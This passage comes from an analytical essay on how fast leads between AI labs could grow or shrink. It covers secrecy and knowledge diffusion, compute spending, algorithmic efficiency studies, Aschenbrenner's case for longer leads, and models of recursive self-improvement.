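That is 5.7 months after one step and 17 months after nine steps. The two labs' times for any single step differ by only 4 months on average, but by the ninth step the labs are 13 months apart on average. Someone who compared only single steps might therefore underestimate how far ahead one lab could get.

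If the labs instead share each step as soon as either finds it, they always start the next one together and the gap stays near one step. Sharing also speeds up both labs, including the leader. The first success on each step comes after 2 months on average, so nine steps take 18 months. Without sharing, even the faster lab needs about 29.

Outsiders have measured short gaps between leading companies, but plenty of information was spreading between those companies through papers, products and gossip. The measurements are therefore weak evidence of how large the gaps would become without that sharing.

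If two labs each had enough staff to attempt all nine steps at once, they would finish in about 11 months, and the standard deviation of the gap between them would fall from 17 months to 7. The gap would also vary less if steps that are slow for one lab tended to be slow for the other. A correlation of 0.75 between their times would reduce the standard deviation from 17 months to 8.5.

A steady advantage has the opposite effect. If one lab averages 4 months per step and the other 5, the slower lab falls another month behind at every step and is 9 months behind by the end. A difference in speed doesn't average out over many steps the way luck partly does.

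### Why rivals might stay close

The best reason to expect high correlation is that the leading developers share so much: training, tools, published ancestors and benchmarks.

Benchmarks alone can lead dissimilar companies to build similar models. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) describes a model in which developers divide their spending among abilities such as mathematics and coding to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. In one example, two developers with very different strengths each put their whole budget into a different kind of investment. Their models still end up with almost identical ability profiles, because both developers respond to the same scoring weights.

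Raman and colleagues also used data from the public leaderboard LM Arena and the model marketplace OpenRouter. They found that developers improved most in the categories where they lagged and that the frontier became more crowded, but that developers kept some of their distinctive strengths. Companies can see from the rankings where they are behind, so part of this catching up depends on an existence signal that the third level of secrecy would remove.

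Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time a secret stays valuable its shelf life, which depends partly on how soon someone else finds the same thing. They think some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might give one for years. This range fits the waiting-time example, with its two kinds of technique, better than it fits the idea of a single typical lead.

### Aschenbrenner's case for longer leads

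Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that he expected leads among labs and countries to grow because the leading labs had stopped publishing and academic researchers were contributing surprisingly little. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that open models were good because researchers had published everything until a couple of years earlier, including the Transformer and the basic scaling laws.

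Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold each year. At that rate, a lab that keeps two years of progress secret has roughly a tenfold advantage, and one that keeps four years secret has a hundredfold advantage. He put the value of American secrets in this range. By comparison, he thought export controls raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. He also thought security was so poor that the secrets would leak within two years.

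Aschenbrenner counted reinforcement learning among the coming breakthroughs, and OpenAI released o1 later that year. He thought leaked or stolen secrets were the most likely way for China to stay competitive, but DeepSeek seems to have matched o1 mostly through its own work. That suggests he underestimated independent discovery, at least where rivals know that a capability exists.

His most interesting comparison is with trading firms. People told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet such firms keep their advantages. Their rivals are clever and well funded and study the same markets, so independent discovery must sometimes be slow. This is secondhand evidence, though, and unlike an AI company that sells its models, a trading firm never has to show customers what it has found.

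The decline in publication is also uneven. DeepSeek and Moonshot still publish detailed papers on their methods, so labs keep getting new shared sources to build on. But American labs can read those papers while publishing much less themselves. In the model with nine steps, the leader would then get the follower's discoveries without sharing its own, which favors the leader more than if neither shared anything.

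*Agreements Have a Clock* uses illustrative numbers to show how much a follower depends on the leader. A follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. Without diffusion, and with nothing else changed, the same equation gives about 20 months. If the leader kept going, a follower without diffusion would keep falling further behind, because its own research runs at roughly an eighth of the leader's pace.

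The 81% is calculated from assumptions about the initial lag and the catch-up time, so a different scenario would give a different share. Computing power affects the result even more than diffusion does. A follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader.

### Computing power and the value of an algorithm

A lead based on chips doesn't disappear when a rival discovers the same technique. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The report accepts that knowing something is possible helps rivals achieve it, which it calls a "four minute mile" effect. But richer labs can copy ideas too, so Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold difference in spending. Even a company that immediately understood a new model might need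 another three months to train its own.

Mertens and colleagues attributed 80–90% of the differences at the frontier to training compute, and they also measured the contribution of better methods. Between early 2023 and early 2025, methods shared across the industry reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, while the computation used for the best models grew about 5,000-fold. Private methods mattered more for small models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

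These results suggest that secret methods alone would not keep a company at the frontier for long, but the study has major limitations. It excluded reasoning models, and for many closed models it used outside estimates of size and training data. It also treats the benefits of computation and algorithms as separate, which they may not be.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that some algorithms are worth more to developers with more chips. They trained small Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network. The Transformer needed about 1/8 as much computation as the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about 1/29 as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend gives the Transformer a 77-fold advantage at the scale of 2017 and a 352-fold advantage at the scale of 2023.

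Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the Transformer and from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. The value of both changes depends on the scale of training. The largest models in their experiments had only about 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations.

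Both changes were published, so no company kept the advantage. If Google had kept the Transformer secret and nobody else had found it, rivals using LSTMs would have fallen further behind as models grew. A single secret can produce a lead that grows without any further discoveries. A small lab may also struggle to rediscover such a technique, because it may see only a small part of the benefit in its experiments.

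However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that about half of the 36 innovations it examined from the pretraining of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed no more computation to develop than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The experiments that produced the Transformer ran on one machine with eight older GPUs.

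So a follower may have enough computation to make the discovery but benefit less from it. Barnett counted only the experiments in the final papers, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests at full scale. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount required rose about 2.5-fold each year. If that trend continues, rediscovery with few chips will be harder than it was in the past.

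Anthropic argues that the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. This is a forecast from a company with an interest in both policies. It also combines the effects of the two, so it doesn't show how much of the lead would come from stopping distillation.

### When AI does the research

Leads could grow much faster if a better model helps its owner build the next one. Suppose AI tools cut the leader's average time per step from 4 months to 2, while a rival without them still needs 4. The leader would then finish nine steps 18 months before the rival, on average.

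Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this process would sustain itself without more chips or staff. Let $u$ be the proportional increase in research effort from a model that is one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Let $r$ be the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. With existing estimates of how efficiency affects the index, one extra point leads to about $6.5\,r\,u$ further points, and progress keeps accelerating if

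$$6.5\, r\, u > 1.$$

Cunningham and colleagues take $r$ to be about 1, so $u$ has to exceed 15%. To estimate $u$, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup from Claude. Over the 16 points Claude had gained since early 2025, that comes to 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the benefit per point is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

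The threshold depends heavily on $r$. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Those values lower the threshold to between 8% and 13%, and the 9% estimate would already exceed 8%. The paper itself concludes that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

A shortage of chips could still prevent a runaway lead. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite results from two models of how AI companies do research. In the first, additional researchers, human or AI, can largely make up for a shortage of computing power. In the second, experiments have to grow along with frontier models, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more chips. The data were too limited to show which model is right.

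As research speeds up, a follower could also stay two months behind while the gap in capability grew much larger. Redwood Research, in discussing how far ahead of outsiders AI company employees are, points out that two months of information might contain far more once research is faster.

How long a lead lasts then depends heavily on whether the leader sells access to its best model. If it does, rivals can use the model in their own research, as Alibaba allegedly used Claude, and everyone's research speeds up. If the leader keeps the model in-house, only its own research benefits, and rivals may not know they need to respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* presents a model in which a longer delay before a new capability becomes visible lets a company build a larger lead before its rival can react.
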